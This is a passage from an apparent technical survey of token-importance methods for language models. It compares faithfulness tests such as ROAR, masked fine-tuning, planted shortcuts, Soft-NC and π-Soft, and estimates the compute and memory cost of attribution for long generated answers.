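| Recurrent: gradient × input | −10.7 | 28.0 | 28.4 | 33.7 | 53.9 |
| Recurrent: Integrated Gradients | −13.9 | 37.8 | 32.5 | 11.4 | 25.9 |
| RoBERTa: gradient norm | 50.7 | 26.1 | 25.4 | 57.9 | 34.0 |
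| RoBERTa: gradient × input | 41.0 | 18.6 | 16.9 | 53.4 | 22.4 |
| RoBERTa: Integrated Gradients | 56.7 | 32.9 | 35.1 | 26.1 | −27.9 |

No method performed consistently well across models or across tasks. On SNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, Integrated Gradients was the worst method for the recurrent network and the best for RoBERTa. It also did best on both sets of film reviews, and worst on the hospital records of diabetes patients and on bAbI-3, a set of artificial reasoning puzzles.

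Attention did much better than the 2019 experiments suggested. It was among the best methods for the recurrent network on every dataset except SST. Integrated Gradients took about 50 times as much computation as the plain gradient and often did no better. However, Madsen and colleagues used a zero baseline for Integrated Gradients, and Enguehard's later results suggest that using a mask token as the baseline might have helped.

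Some of the differences are uncertain. For RoBERTa on bAbI-3, the confidence interval for Integrated Gradients runs from about −77 to −10. On the diabetes records, the interval for the gradient norm runs from 38 to 72.

Retraining also means that the test measures whether the highlighted words carried information that a newly trained model needs, while the deployed model may have used other words. Suppose the deployed model relied on a film's title, which predicts nothing. Masking the title and retraining would not lower accuracy, so a method that correctly exposed the mistake would get no credit. Testing one method on one dataset, with ten masking steps and five runs each, also takes about 50 rounds of training, which is not practical for a large language model.

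Masking can also reveal the correct label. A method that explains the correct label marks "bad" as important in negative reviews, so the tester masks it there but may leave it in positive ones. The new model can then learn that reviews with a visible "bad" are positive. This raises the model's accuracy and makes the method look less faithful than it is. Madsen and colleagues argue that this leak can't make a method look more faithful.

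### Models trained to accept masked text

Retraining would be unnecessary if the original model could already handle masked text. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) build such a model in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*. Pretraining for RoBERTa and BERT does include masked tokens, but usually only 12% or 15% of the text is masked, while a deletion test masks up to 100%. Fine-tuning on a specific task may also erase what the model learned about the mask token.

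Their fine-tuning leaves half of the texts in each training batch intact so that the model still learns the ordinary task. For each text in the other half, it draws a masking rate between 0% and 100% and masks that share of the tokens at random. The deletion test uses the same model that makes predictions for users, so the results apply to that model. The test follows Recursive ROAR but skips the retraining.

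An importance method doesn't select tokens at random, so masking them might still produce unusual input. Madsen and colleagues check for this by recording how the model's internal values are distributed on randomly masked validation texts, then calculating how surprising the values are when the method chooses what to mask. A very surprising result would invalidate the deletion test, but they acknowledge that an unsurprising one doesn't prove the input is normal, because a statistical test can't prove its null hypothesis.

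They evaluated nine importance methods on 16 classification datasets. The new fine-tuning made methods that mask tokens consistently more faithful, and it improved some gradient methods too. The masking methods were generally more faithful than the gradient methods. Evidently, some of the poor results for masking-based scores on ordinary models come from how those models react to masks.

One of the nine methods searches directly for the masking order that gives the best test result. The search keeps several promising partial orders and extends each by one token at a time. Because it optimises the same quantity that the test measures, a high score is not independent evidence that the method is faithful.

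This approach can't test a model already trained in the usual way. Fine-tuning with masks may also lead a model to rely on different words, so the results hold only for the new model. The experiments covered classifiers with a mask token, but Madsen and colleagues expect the idea to work for any language model with enough capacity.

### Planted shortcuts

In deletion and retraining tests, testers infer which tokens a model used from changes in its performance. They can instead choose a token in advance and train a model to rely on it. For example, they can add a made-up word to some film reviews and label all of those reviews positive. A classifier trained on this data will probably rely on the word, which the testers can check by adding it to negative reviews and seeing whether the predictions flip. If they do, a faithful method should give the made-up word the highest score.

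*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* turns this idea into a protocol with two metrics and applies it to many versions of four popular methods. Some versions that earlier work had dismissed were better at finding the shortcuts than versions it had recommended. As with Recursive ROAR, the results depended on both the model and the task. The test also resembles a real use of importance scores, since developers want to find out when a classifier's high accuracy comes from a quirk of the data.

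Madsen and colleagues consider planted shortcuts more valid than the other alternatives they review, but limited in scope. A model may behave very differently when a text contains a shortcut, so a method that finds the shortcut may still fail on ordinary text. Shortcuts also concentrate the evidence in very few words, while a summary can draw on facts scattered over several pages.

### Consistency and randomisation checks

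Other checks use neither deletion nor planted evidence. In 2022, Zaman and Belinkov compared a model's scores for a text with its scores for translations of that text, reasoning that similar inputs should get similar explanations. Madsen and colleagues object that the model may process the languages differently, in which case faithful scores should differ too.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. A second test used a model trained on shuffled labels. A map that hardly changes in these tests can't depend much on what the model learned. Plain gradient maps changed clearly, but guided backpropagation, a modified gradient method, kept producing maps that mostly traced the outlines of objects.

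Attention rollout in a deep decoder would fail the same check, because it assigns nearly all the importance to the first token whether or not the model is trained. Its scores hardly differ between a trained model that can translate and an untrained one that can't.

Passing the check shows much less. Averaged attention would pass easily, because training produces attention sinks that the untrained model lacks. But a map that puts most of its weight on the opening marker doesn't help find the word that led to "noir".

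Randomisation tests are harder to interpret for language models. Gradient × input multiplies by the embedding, so if the tester randomises the other weights but leaves the embeddings alone, tokens whose embeddings have large norms may get large scores both before and after randomisation. If the tester randomises the embeddings too, the scores change for a reason unrelated to faithfulness. The randomised model also no longer predicts "noir" with any confidence, so the tester is comparing the explanation of a confident prediction with that of a nearly random one. Passing any check on one model also guarantees little about another, because developers can train a model to produce misleading importance scores.

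### Soft deletion for generated text

A classifier chooses among a few labels, so a tester can follow the probability of one of them. A language model chooses from a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens. Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, found that disturbing the prompt often pushed the original token's probability almost to zero, whichever words they disturbed. They therefore compare the whole distribution over the vocabulary before and after, using the Hellinger distance

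$$H(P, P') = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \sqrt{\sum_{v} \left(\sqrt{p_v} - \sqrt{p'_v}\right)^2} ,$$

which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap.

They also replace hard deletion with a random version that uses the scores as probabilities. To test sufficiency, the tester keeps token $i$ with probability $s_i$ and otherwise sets its embedding to zero. To test comprehensiveness, the tester removes it with probability $s_i$. Let $H_0$ be the distance between the original prediction and the prediction for an input of zeros. The two metrics, normalised soft sufficiency and comprehensiveness, are

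$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\ H_0 - H_{\text{keep}})}{H_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{H_{\text{remove}}}{H_0} .$$

Higher values are better for both metrics. For example, when $H_0$ is 0.8, both metrics are 0.75 if keeping tokens according to their scores moves the prediction by 0.2 and removing them moves it by 0.6. Unlike ordinary deletion, these metrics depend on the size of every score as well as on the ranking.

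ReAGent is an importance method that needs only the model's output probabilities. It picks 30% of the prompt's tokens at random, replaces them with words that RoBERTa predicts for those positions, and measures how much the target token's probability changes. If the probability falls, ReAGent raises the scores of the replaced tokens and lowers the others, and if it rises, ReAGent does the reverse. It repeats this until the target token stays among the model's top three predictions when the lowest-scoring tokens are replaced.

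Zhao and Shan compared ReAGent with seven methods on six decoder models, three each from the GPT and OPT families, with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters. They used three tasks and reported the logarithm of the ratio of each method's score to that of random scores, so zero means no better than random. In the LongRA task, each text mentions a place such as Japan, inserts an irrelevant sentence, and leads up to a related word such as "Tokyo". Averaged over the models, ReAGent's Soft-NC on LongRA was 5.40, compared with 1.87 for Integrated Gradients, 1.42 for gradient × input and −0.28 for averaged attention. ReAGent's lead was small on a biography task, where it scored 1.98 and the next best method, LIME, scored 1.91. ReAGent came first in 17 of 18 averages by task or model.

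The established methods' scores depended heavily on the model family. Averaged over the tasks, Integrated Gradients had a Soft-NC of 2.4 to 3.4 on the GPT models but only 0.1 to 0.3 on the OPT models. LIME scored 2.1 to 3.5 on the GPT models and below random on two of the three OPT models.

ReAGent's lead is less secure than it appears from the averages. For the smallest GPT model on LongRA, Zhao and Shan list seven ReAGent runs with different settings, and the Soft-NC scores range from 1.48 to 4.01. The main comparison uses the highest score. Integrated Gradients scored 1.83 in that comparison, which is higher than ReAGent's score in three of the seven runs.

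In LongRA, the answer depends on the place name and not on the irrelevant sentence, so Zhao and Shan also checked whether each method's top-ranked words included the place name and avoided that sentence. On the same small model, ReAGent did not show the large advantage it had on Soft-NC. It included the place name 93% of the time, close to averaged attention's 94% and below Integrated Gradients' 99%. It avoided the irrelevant sentence entirely 71% of the time, the same as averaged attention and more often than Integrated Gradients, at 50%. Rollout avoided that sentence most often, at 93%, but included the place name only 36% of the time. Its bias toward the start of a text would explain both results.

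### Equalising the amount of text

One reason may be that Soft-NC and Soft-NS don't give every method the same amount of text. The expected number of tokens kept in the sufficiency test is the sum of the scores. If a prompt has ten words, a method whose scores average 0.6 keeps about six, and one whose scores average 0.3 keeps about three. The first method has an advantage even if its ranking is no better, because the model receives twice as much of the prompt. In the comprehensiveness test, the first method removes about six words and the second about three, which again favours the first.

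Huang and Chan showed how large this effect can be on film reviews with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The test kept an average of 80 words with random scores, 62 with Grad-ELLM, 18 to 21 with the gradient methods, and 8 with Value Zeroing. Random scores got a Soft-NS of 0.132, compared with 0.138 for Grad-ELLM and 0.089 for Integrated Gradients. Since random scores beat every established method, Soft-NS must be measuring something other than faithfulness.

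The unequal amounts may also have affected the ReAGent comparison. If its logarithms are natural, a value of 5.4 means that ReAGent's Soft-NC was about 220 times that of random scores. Since the Hellinger distance can't exceed 1, removing tokens at random must have had almost no effect. That would be surprising if both methods had removed the same amount of text.

Huang and Chan's correction, π-Soft, raises all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average equals a target $\pi$:

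$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi .$$

For example, scores of 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09 average 0.42. To raise the average to a target of 0.6, the tester takes their square roots, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The order is unchanged, and every method now keeps or removes the same expected number of tokens. Huang and Chan repeat this for 19 targets from 0.05 to 0.95, with 15 random draws each, and report the area under the resulting curve. The correction can't raise a score of exactly zero, so a method that gives zero to half the tokens can't reach a target above 0.5.

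The table shows the averages over three classification and two generation tasks. The attention scores come from the last layer only.

| Method | Llama, sufficiency | Mistral, sufficiency | Llama, comprehensiveness | Mistral, comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.493 | 0.461 | 0.768 | 0.507 |
| Plain gradient | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.878 | 0.490 |
| Gradient × input | 0.504 | 0.467 | 0.878 | 0.493 |
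| Integrated Gradients | 0.504 | 0.458 | 0.864 | 0.499 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.505 | 0.460 | 0.887 | 0.517 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.495 | 0.463 | 0.766 | 0.516 |
| ReAGent | 0.459 | 0.419 | 0.761 | 0.502 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 | 0.454 | 0.919 | 0.520 |
| Random scores | 0.427 | 0.365 | 0.779 | 0.499 |

Every method beat random scores on sufficiency, but the gradient methods, attention and Value Zeroing performed almost equally well. Random scores had nearly won on the original metric and no longer do, so the correction works as intended.

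Grad-ELLM had the highest average comprehensiveness on both models, but the evidence that it is better than the other methods is weak. Its lead on Llama comes from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where it scored 2.40 and attention scored 1.57. Scores on the other four tasks were all below 1, so BoolQ dominates the average. Without BoolQ, Value Zeroing and attention lead with 0.57, followed by DeepLIFT and Grad-ELLM with 0.55. On Mistral, Grad-ELLM leads DeepLIFT by only 0.003. Grad-ELLM also had an advantage because Huang and Chan had tuned its number of layers on these same metrics.

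The comprehensiveness test only weakly separates importance methods from random scores. On Mistral, random scores did as well as Integrated Gradients and better than the plain gradient, and on one set of film reviews they had the best result. Huang and Chan note that methods tended to beat random scores only when the target $\pi$ was above 0.5. They can't tell whether this is because models need a lot of context or because the methods rank the top tokens badly.

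ReAGent did poorly here, doing worse than random importance scores on comprehensiveness for Llama. But Huang and Chan limited it to 32 rounds per run to save time, while Zhao and Shan allowed thousands. The two studies therefore tested rather different versions of the method, and neither settles how good it is.

The results depended as much on the test as on the model. Huang and Chan also ran an ordinary deletion test, removing 5% of the tokens at a time and recording how often the predicted label flipped. On Mistral, attention came first (0.302), ahead of Value Zeroing (0.283) and Grad-ELLM (0.271). On Llama, attention did better than gradient × input on film reviews (0.257 against 0.193) but worse on BoolQ (0.239 against 0.296). With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, attention had the best π-Soft sufficiency and was a close second on comprehensiveness.

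Removing a token from a transformer's input removes its content and also causes the attention heads to redistribute their attention among the remaining tokens. Huang and Chan separated these effects by repeating the test with every attention weight frozen at its original value. Grad-ELLM then fell to seventh of nine on comprehensiveness for Llama but still came first for Mistral. Freezing attention is useful for measuring what content the model took from each token in the original run, but it can't measure the importance of a word like "French" that mattered by directing attention to other tokens.

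Soft deletion reduces the problem of unnatural input but does not solve it. The tester still replaces whole embeddings with zeros, and Huang and Chan acknowledge that the resulting input may differ from any real text.

### Top-k drop and the linear datamodeling score

People who use importance scores to check a long answer usually want to find a few sentences in a document. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore test scores on sources, which can be tokens, sentences or paragraphs, and measure the effect on a whole generated statement $Y$. Their first metric is the top-k drop,

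$$\log p(Y \mid X) - \log p(Y \mid X \setminus \text{top-}k) ,$$

the fall in the statement's log-probability after removing the $k$ highest-scored sources. They used $k = 5$ and treated each sentence of an answer as a separate statement. The drop adds up over the statement's tokens, so a long statement can show a larger drop than a short one. Comparisons between methods are fair only on the same statements.

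The top-k drop ignores every score outside the top $k$. The linear datamodeling score uses all of them. The tester draws many random subsets of the sources, and for each subset $v$ adds up the scores of the sources it keeps. This sum is the predicted effect. The tester also runs the model on each subset and records the probability $f(v)$ that it gives to the original statement. The metric is the rank correlation between predictions and results:

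$$\text{LDS} = \rho\Big(\{f(v^{(1)}), \dots, f(v^{(m)})\},\ \big\{\textstyle\sum_{i \in v^{(1)}} \tau_i, \dots, \sum_{i \in v^{(m)}} \tau_i\big\}\Big) .$$

Here $\tau_i$ is the score of source $i$. Doubling every score changes nothing, but the scores' relative sizes matter. If three sources have scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3, the method predicts that the second and third together contribute more to the answer than the first. A method can rank all three sources correctly and still get this prediction wrong.

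The two mentions of "black" show how the metrics treat redundancy. With $k = 1$, the top-k drop is zero for every method, because either mention alone is enough for the answer. With $k = 2$, any method that ranks both at the top gets the full drop. The linear datamodeling score can be computed over the four possible subsets, which keep neither mention, the first, the second or both. The model is confident unless both mentions are removed. Scoring each mention one half gives a correlation of 0.82, and crediting only the first gives 0.58. Leave-one-out scores both mentions zero, so it predicts the same result for every subset and the correlation is undefined.

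Even giving the two clues equal credit can't reach 1 here, because a sum of scores can't express that either clue alone is enough. A low test score can therefore mean that the method is poor or that the model combines its sources in a way additive scores can't describe. Fitting separate importance scores to each answer from many random removals gives a practical estimate of the highest test score an additive method can reach. Cohen-Wang and colleagues treat such fits roughly as an upper limit for AT2.

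The random subsets keep each source with probability one half, so this metric mostly tests the model on contexts with about half their content missing. A user may want to know whether one sentence in a complete document mattered, and removing one sentence is a much smaller change. Scores that accurately predict the effects of large removals can still be wrong about that sentence, especially if the document states the same fact elsewhere.

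## The cost of scoring tokens at every decoding step

Making a heat map for every token of a long answer requires a large table of scores. In their paper on the software library *Inseq*, Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues (2023) write this table as a matrix with one column per output token, where entry $A_{ij}$ is the importance of input token $i$ for output token $j$.

A backward pass scores every input token for a single target, which fills one column. When a method instead removes an input token and re-scores the finished answer, a single run of the model gives the new probability of every output token, filling one row. The computation a method needs depends largely on whether it fills columns or rows, and on how long the prompt and the answer are.

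### Counting operations

Most of a language model's arithmetic is multiplying vectors by weight matrices. For each token, the model uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition, so a forward pass takes about $2P$ operations, where $P$ is the number of parameters or, in a mixture-of-experts model, the number of parameters each token uses.

The backward pass multiplies gradients by the transposes of the same matrices, which takes about another $2P$ operations per token. Training needs a further $2P$ to compute gradients for the weights. Importance scores don't use the weight gradients, so an analyst can skip computing them, as Liu and colleagues did. A forward and a backward pass then take about $4P$ operations per token instead of $6P$.

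This count leaves out small items, such as normalisation, and the comparisons between tokens in attention, which can become a large item. At position $n$, each attention layer compares the token's query with $n$ keys and adds up $n$ value vectors, which takes about $4nd$ operations for vectors of width $d$. Over a whole text, this term grows with the square of the length. In a model with 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and a width of 4,096, it adds 8% to the operations needed for a token at position 2,500. At about position 30,500, it equals the operations needed for the weight matrices, so the count is far too low for very long texts.

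### A worked case

Let this model read a prompt of 2,000 tokens and write an answer of 500. With a key-value cache it processes each token once, so generation takes

$$2{,}500 \times 1.6 \times 10^{10} = 4 \times 10^{13}$$

operations. To compute gradient × input in the most direct way, the analyst runs a fresh forward and backward pass over the whole prefix at every step. The prefixes grow from 2,000 tokens to 2,499 and add up to 1,124,750. At $4P$ operations per token, this takes $3.6 \times 10^{16}$ operations, 900 times as many as generation.

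For a prompt of $N$ tokens and an answer of $T$, the ratio is approximately

$$\frac{4P\,(NT + T^2/2)}{2P\,(N + T)} = \frac{T\,(2N + T)}{N + T} .$$

The number of parameters cancels, so the ratio does not depend on model size. It is close to $2T$ when the prompt is much longer than the answer, and close to $T$ when the answer is much longer than the prompt. If a reasoning model writes 10,000 tokens after the same prompt, the ratio is about 11,700.

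About half of this work is unnecessary. Since no token can attend to later ones, a single forward pass over the finished text gives the same logits as the 500 separate passes. The analyst can keep the intermediate values from that pass and run one backward pass from each target. The backward passes take $1.8 \times 10^{16}$ operations if each covers only its own prefix, or $2 \times 10^{16}$ if the software always covers the whole text. This reduces the ratio from 900 to between 450 and 500 without changing the scores.

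Integrated Gradients with 50 points multiplies these figures by 50. The direct version takes $1.8 \times 10^{18}$ operations, 45,000 times as many as generation. Sharing the forward passes roughly halves this too, because at each point on the path, each step's blended prefix is the beginning of the next step's.

Adding the 500 log-probabilities into one target would require a single backward pass, but it would also merge the 500 columns into one.

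### When removal is cheaper than gradients

Leave-one-out scores for the 2,000 prompt tokens take 2,000 forward passes, each re-scoring the whole answer. That is 2,000 times the compute of generation, and more than gradients need. But the number of passes depends on the length of the prompt, not the answer. With a 200-token prompt and a 5,000-token answer, leave-one-out takes 200 forward passes, while gradients take 5,000 backward passes. Scoring how earlier answer tokens affect later ones would require removing answer tokens too.

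Removing a token changes nothing before it, so the analyst can reuse the cached keys and values up to that point. In the worked case, this lowers the ratio from 2,000 to about 1,200. Removing larger pieces of text saves more. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removed whole sentences when running perturbation methods on long texts, which typically made the methods 20 to 50 times faster. Every token in a sentence then gets the same score.

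The random removals that Cohen-Wang and colleagues used for comparison need at least 32 forward passes. The same passes can also be used to score every output token, since each pass produces the probabilities of all 500 and the analyst can fit separate scores to each. But Cohen-Wang and colleagues explained whole sentences, and 32 passes may give noisy scores for single tokens.

ReAGent can't share its runs in this way. Zhao and Shan apply it separately to each output token, because it keeps adjusting its scores until they satisfy a condition on that token. Each round runs the model once to update the scores and once to check the condition, so 32 rounds take 64 forward passes per output token. In the worked case, that is 28,800 times the computation needed for generation. Relying on forward passes saves memory, but by this count it doesn't also minimise computation, as Zhao and Shan say it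 does. ReAGent takes 32 times as many operations as computing a gradient from scratch at each step.

DecompX computes the entire matrix in one pass, but it carries a separate vector for each input token, which multiplies the number of operations by about 1,250 for a text of 2,500 tokens.

### From operations to seconds

An operation count overstates how slow attribution is compared with ordinary generation. When a model generates one token at a time, the graphics card has to read all the weights from memory at every step and uses each of them for only one token. At 16 bits each, 8 billion weights take up 16 GB. An Nvidia A100 can read roughly $2 \times 10^{12}$ bytes and perform roughly $3 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second. At those rates, reading the weights takes 8 milliseconds per step and the arithmetic takes about 0.05 milliseconds, so the card spends nearly all its time waiting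 for memory.

Attribution passes process thousands of positions in parallel, so the card reads each weight once and uses it for all of them. At the card's limits, the two procedures would take the following times:

- Generation: about 0.1 seconds for the prompt and 4 seconds for the 500 output tokens.
- Fresh forward and backward passes at every step: 120 seconds.

The ratio is about 30 instead of 900. Integrated Gradients with 50 points would still take 100 minutes. These are lower limits, since no software reaches a card's full speed.

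The advantage shrinks when a server generates answers for many users together, because it uses each reading of the weights for all of them. Each answer then takes less server time to generate, and the ratio rises back towards 900. The larger figure is therefore the better estimate for a company that wants to attach importance scores to every answer it serves.

Real timings also depend on the software. Based on the operation count, a forward and a backward pass should take equally long, but they did not in the timings by Liu and colleagues or in those by Cohen-Wang and colleagues.

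### Memory for the backward pass

A backward pass needs many of the intermediate values from the forward pass. For instance, computing the gradient through an activation function requires the function's input. The number of stored values depends on the model and the software. A plausible figure for a model of this width is 50,000 per token and layer, which comes to 8 GB for 2,500 tokens at 16 bits. Together with the weights, that already fills a 24 GB card.

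The key-value cache for the same text takes about 0.33 GB if groups of four heads share their keys and values, as in many current models. It can't replace the stored activations, because it has no queries and nothing from the feed-forward blocks. Generation software also normally switches off the recording of derivatives. If the analyst runs a backward pass from "noir" using the cache, the gradient stops at the cached keys and values of "black" and never reaches the embedding, because the software treats those keys and values as constants.

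Some methods need only part of the backward pass. Grad-ELLM stops at the attention outputs of the last position, and Huang and Chan note that it requires no additional forward passes. Its formula allows a larger saving because the last position can't affect any earlier one, so the backward pass has to cover only that position, and the cache supplies the rest. In the worked case, this would add about 20% to the operations of generation, but it might double the time because the card has to read the weights again for each backward pass. The method needs less computation because it leaves out how earlier layers moved information between words.

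For methods that need gradients at the embeddings, recomputation saves memory but takes more time. The software stores only the input to each layer, about 0.66 GB in the worked case, and reruns the layer when the backward pass reaches it. This adds a forward pass to each backward pass, so the direct procedure takes $6P$ operations per token instead of $4P$, and the ratio of its operations to those of generation rises from 900 to 1,350. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a method for explaining a whole response at once, recomputes each layer in this way.

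If the software recomputes every layer separately for each of the 500 targets, it loses the saving from sharing the forward pass. Processing the targets in groups of 50 avoids most of this repetition, because each layer then has to run again only ten times. The 50 sets of gradients take up about 1 GB of memory between layers and more inside them.

### Why attention weights are not quite free

The model computes attention weights anyway, but the implementation may not store them. An ordinary implementation writes the full matrix of weights for each head to memory. With 32 layers of 32 heads each, the matrices for 2,500 tokens take 12.8 GB at 16 bits per entry. Fused kernels such as FlashAttention produce the same output without storing the full matrix. They compute the weights for one small block, multiply them by the value vectors, add the result to the output and reuse the space for the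 next block.

An analyst who wants only the rows for the 500 output tokens needs

$$1{,}124{,}750 \times 1{,}024 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 2.3 \text{ GB} .$$

For an answer of 10,000 tokens, the rows take 143 GB. Storing all of them is usually unnecessary, because the software can average the heads, or combine them with AT2's coefficients, by adding each layer's weights to a running total and then discarding the weights. The totals for the 500 tokens take about 2 MB.

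To get the rows, the analyst can either switch off the fused kernel during generation or recompute them afterwards. Switching it off uses little memory, because each decoding step computes just one row per head, at most 5 MB in total, and the prompt can still go through the fused kernel. To recompute the rows, the software must save the queries as well, since the cache holds only the keys. This takes about 130 MB for 500 tokens, and the recomputation then needs less than 1% as many operations as generation.

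Systems that use attention to decide which cached tokens to drop face the same difficulty with fused kernels.

Methods that trace attention through the layers, such as rollout, need the attention rows for every position, including those in the prompt. Pan and colleagues measured memory use and running time for FlashTrace, their method for long outputs, which also reads the attention weights layer by layer. On a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters and a context of 2,048 tokens, storing all the attention weights took 35.4 GiB of memory and 1.98 seconds. Recomputing each layer's attention weights when needed took 13.4 GiB and 2.81 seconds.

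This saving of 22 GiB is more than the attention weights alone would explain, since one 16-bit copy of them across the model's 36 layers of 32 heads takes 9 GiB. The software presumably stored them at higher precision or kept extra copies, so an implementation that used less memory to begin with might save less by recomputing them.

### Comparing the methods

The table applies these counts to the worked case. "Shared" means one set of runs serves all 500 output tokens. The memory figures exclude the model and its cache.

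| Method | Passes | Operations relative to generation | Extra memory | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged attention, or AT2 after training | None, but may need to recompute rows | Under 0.01 | 2 MB for combined scores, 2.3 GB for all heads | Attention weights, or queries and keys |
| Grad-ELLM, using the cache | 1 backward per output token, over one position | 0.2 | Very little | Weights and cache |
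| Gradient × input, AttnLRP | 1 backward per output token, 1 shared forward | 450–500 | About 8 GB, less with recomputation | Weights |
| Integrated Gradients, 50 points | 50 backward per output token, 50 shared forward | 22,500–25,000 | About 8 GB for each point processed at once | Weights |
| DecompX | 1 shared forward with split vectors | 1,250 | About 26 GB per layer | Weights |
| Leave-one-out, prompt tokens | 2,000 shared forward | 1,200–2,000 | Very little | Probabilities |
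| Random removals | 32 or more shared forward | 32 or more | Very little | Probabilities |
| ReAGent, 32 rounds | 64 forward per output token | 28,800 | RoBERTa | Probabilities |

AT2's entry leaves out the cost of its training, and AttnLRP also requires changes to the model's code.

The last column matters for models available only through a company's interface. Zhao and Shan point out that such an interface may provide probabilities but not weights, which rules out gradients and attention. The removal methods need the probability of an answer that the analyst supplies, so they are much harder to use when the interface gives probabilities only for newly generated text.

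### Measured times

Few timings have been published for long answers. Pan and colleagues write in their introduction that Integrated Gradients can take over 10 hours to explain a single output of 5,000 tokens, but they don't state the number of points, the prompt length or the hardware.

It seems realistic under the cost model. With a prompt of 100 tokens and an answer of 5,000, the prefixes add up to 13 million tokens. For an 8-billion-parameter model, fresh forward and backward passes over all of them take $4.2 \times 10^{17}$ operations, or 23 minutes at the A100's peak speed. Each point on the path takes that long, so 26 points would take 10 hours.

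Pan and colleagues also ran their own speed tests, on five A800 cards with a total of 400 GB of memory. They kept the input at 100 tokens and varied the output up to 5,000 tokens. At 5,000 tokens, Information Flow Routes, applied to each output token separately, took over 38 minutes, or about 0.46 seconds per token. FlashTrace took under 20 seconds for the whole span.

Integrated Gradients ran out of memory in the longer tests and also failed on most examples from a retrieval benchmark with contexts of only 1,024 tokens. By the estimate above, storing the values for one point on the path at that length takes about 3 GB, so 400 GB should have been more than enough. The software probably processed many points or targets together, or stored much more than it needed. The failures therefore show a problem with that implementation. A version that handles one point at a time would be slow but should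 fit in memory.

Short answers take far less time. On HotpotQA questions with a context of 2,048 tokens, Pan and colleagues report 1.19 seconds per example for AttnLRP and 5.10 for Information Flow Routes. Doubling the context raised these times to 2.63 and 12.71 seconds. For methods of this kind, they explained only the tokens of the final answer, not the model's reasoning. Explaining the reasoning as well would multiply the number of target tokens.

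### What Inseq and Captum support

Inseq first generates the answer, or takes one from the user, and then computes scores for each output token in turn. Sarti and colleagues describe a 2023 release that covers gradients, gradient × input, DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and its discretized version, GradientSHAP, attention weights, LIME and occlusion, which blanks out parts of the input. The target can be a probability, the difference between two candidate tokens, or a measure of the model's uncertainty. Inseq can also merge the scores of word fragments into scores for words.

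Its most useful option for saving time is a start and end position for the attribution. Many questions concern only a short part of the output, and explaining 20 tokens of a 500-token answer takes about 1/25 of the time needed to explain all 500.

Sarti and colleagues, for example, studied gender bias in a Turkish–English translation model using 49 sentences of the form "He/She is a …", each with a different occupation. Turkish has one pronoun for both "he" and "she", so only the decoding step that produced the English pronoun mattered for their question. The model wrote "she" in 5 of the 49 translations.

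They then checked whether the occupation word scored higher for occupations with a more uneven gender balance. The rank correlation was 0.25 for the gradient norm, 0.22 for gradient × input and 0.09 for Integrated Gradients, and only the first two were statistically significant. The method that needs the most computation had the weakest correlation here, although the correlation doesn't directly measure faithfulness.

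Inseq can also load models at 8 bits per weight, which would reduce the weights in the worked case from 16 GB to 8 GB, but intermediate values would still need to be stored. Sarti and colleagues found little difference between 8-bit and full-precision scores, though they describe their check as minimal and manual.

Inseq takes many of its methods from Captum, a general library for explaining PyTorch models. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes the functions for text generation added in version 0.7. These include feature ablation (a leave-one-out method), LIME, Kernel SHAP and sampled Shapley values, as well as gradient methods such as Integrated Gradients. For an answer of several tokens, Captum explains the sum of their log-probabilities by default, but it can also show separate scores for each output token.

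Captum saves computation mainly by letting users decide what counts as one input. In the prompt "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer. His personal interests include", Miglani and colleagues treat the name, city, state, occupation and pronoun as five features and leave the other words unchanged. Feature ablation then takes six runs of the model, one on the original prompt and one for each feature. Exact Shapley values with fixed replacements would take only $2^5 = 32$ runs, while computing them for every token would take an impractical number.

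The user can also supply replacements, such as "Seattle" for "Palm Coast", so that the altered prompt still reads like ordinary text. Replacing a single token of "Palm Coast" could produce the name of a place that doesn't exist.

In their example, the model continued with golf, hiking and cooking. The name "Dave" had a Shapley score of 0.47 for golf and −0.45 for cooking. The city had the largest score for golf, 1.08. The same altered prompts can be used to compute the scores for all three activities, so explaining a longer list would not require another set.

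Both descriptions date from 2023, before AttnLRP and AT2 appeared, and later versions may support more methods.

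## Explaining a long output without a separate pass for each token

Someone who wants to know which parts of a prompt mattered to a 500-token answer as a whole doesn't need 500 heat maps. The analyst can hold the answer fixed and use the sum of its log-probabilities as the target. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y_1, \dots, y_T$, this is

$$F(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) .$$

The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so one backward pass from $F$ gives each prompt token the same total as 500 separate passes would. In the last section's example, the single pass takes about twice as many operations as generating the answer, instead of 450 to 500 times as many.

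This shortcut works for any score that is linear in the target. Gradient × input qualifies, and so does Integrated Gradients if the baseline stays the same. AttnLRP also qualifies when the target is a sum of logits, because its modified backward pass is gradient × input on a partly frozen network.

In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) used the summed target to check whether a model's explanation of its answer draws on the same prompt words as the answer itself. They scored over 85,000 answers and 428,000 explanations from two Llama models, using LIME or Integrated Gradients with 25 points. Explanations could be up to 400 tokens long, so Integrated Gradients would have needed up to 400 times as many backward passes with a separate target for each token.

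### What the total leaves out

The total doesn't show which step used which token. Suppose gradient × input gives three words of the translation prompt these scores:

| Prompt word | "Le" | "chien" | "noir" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| "black" | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| "French" | 2 | 1 | −3 | 0 |

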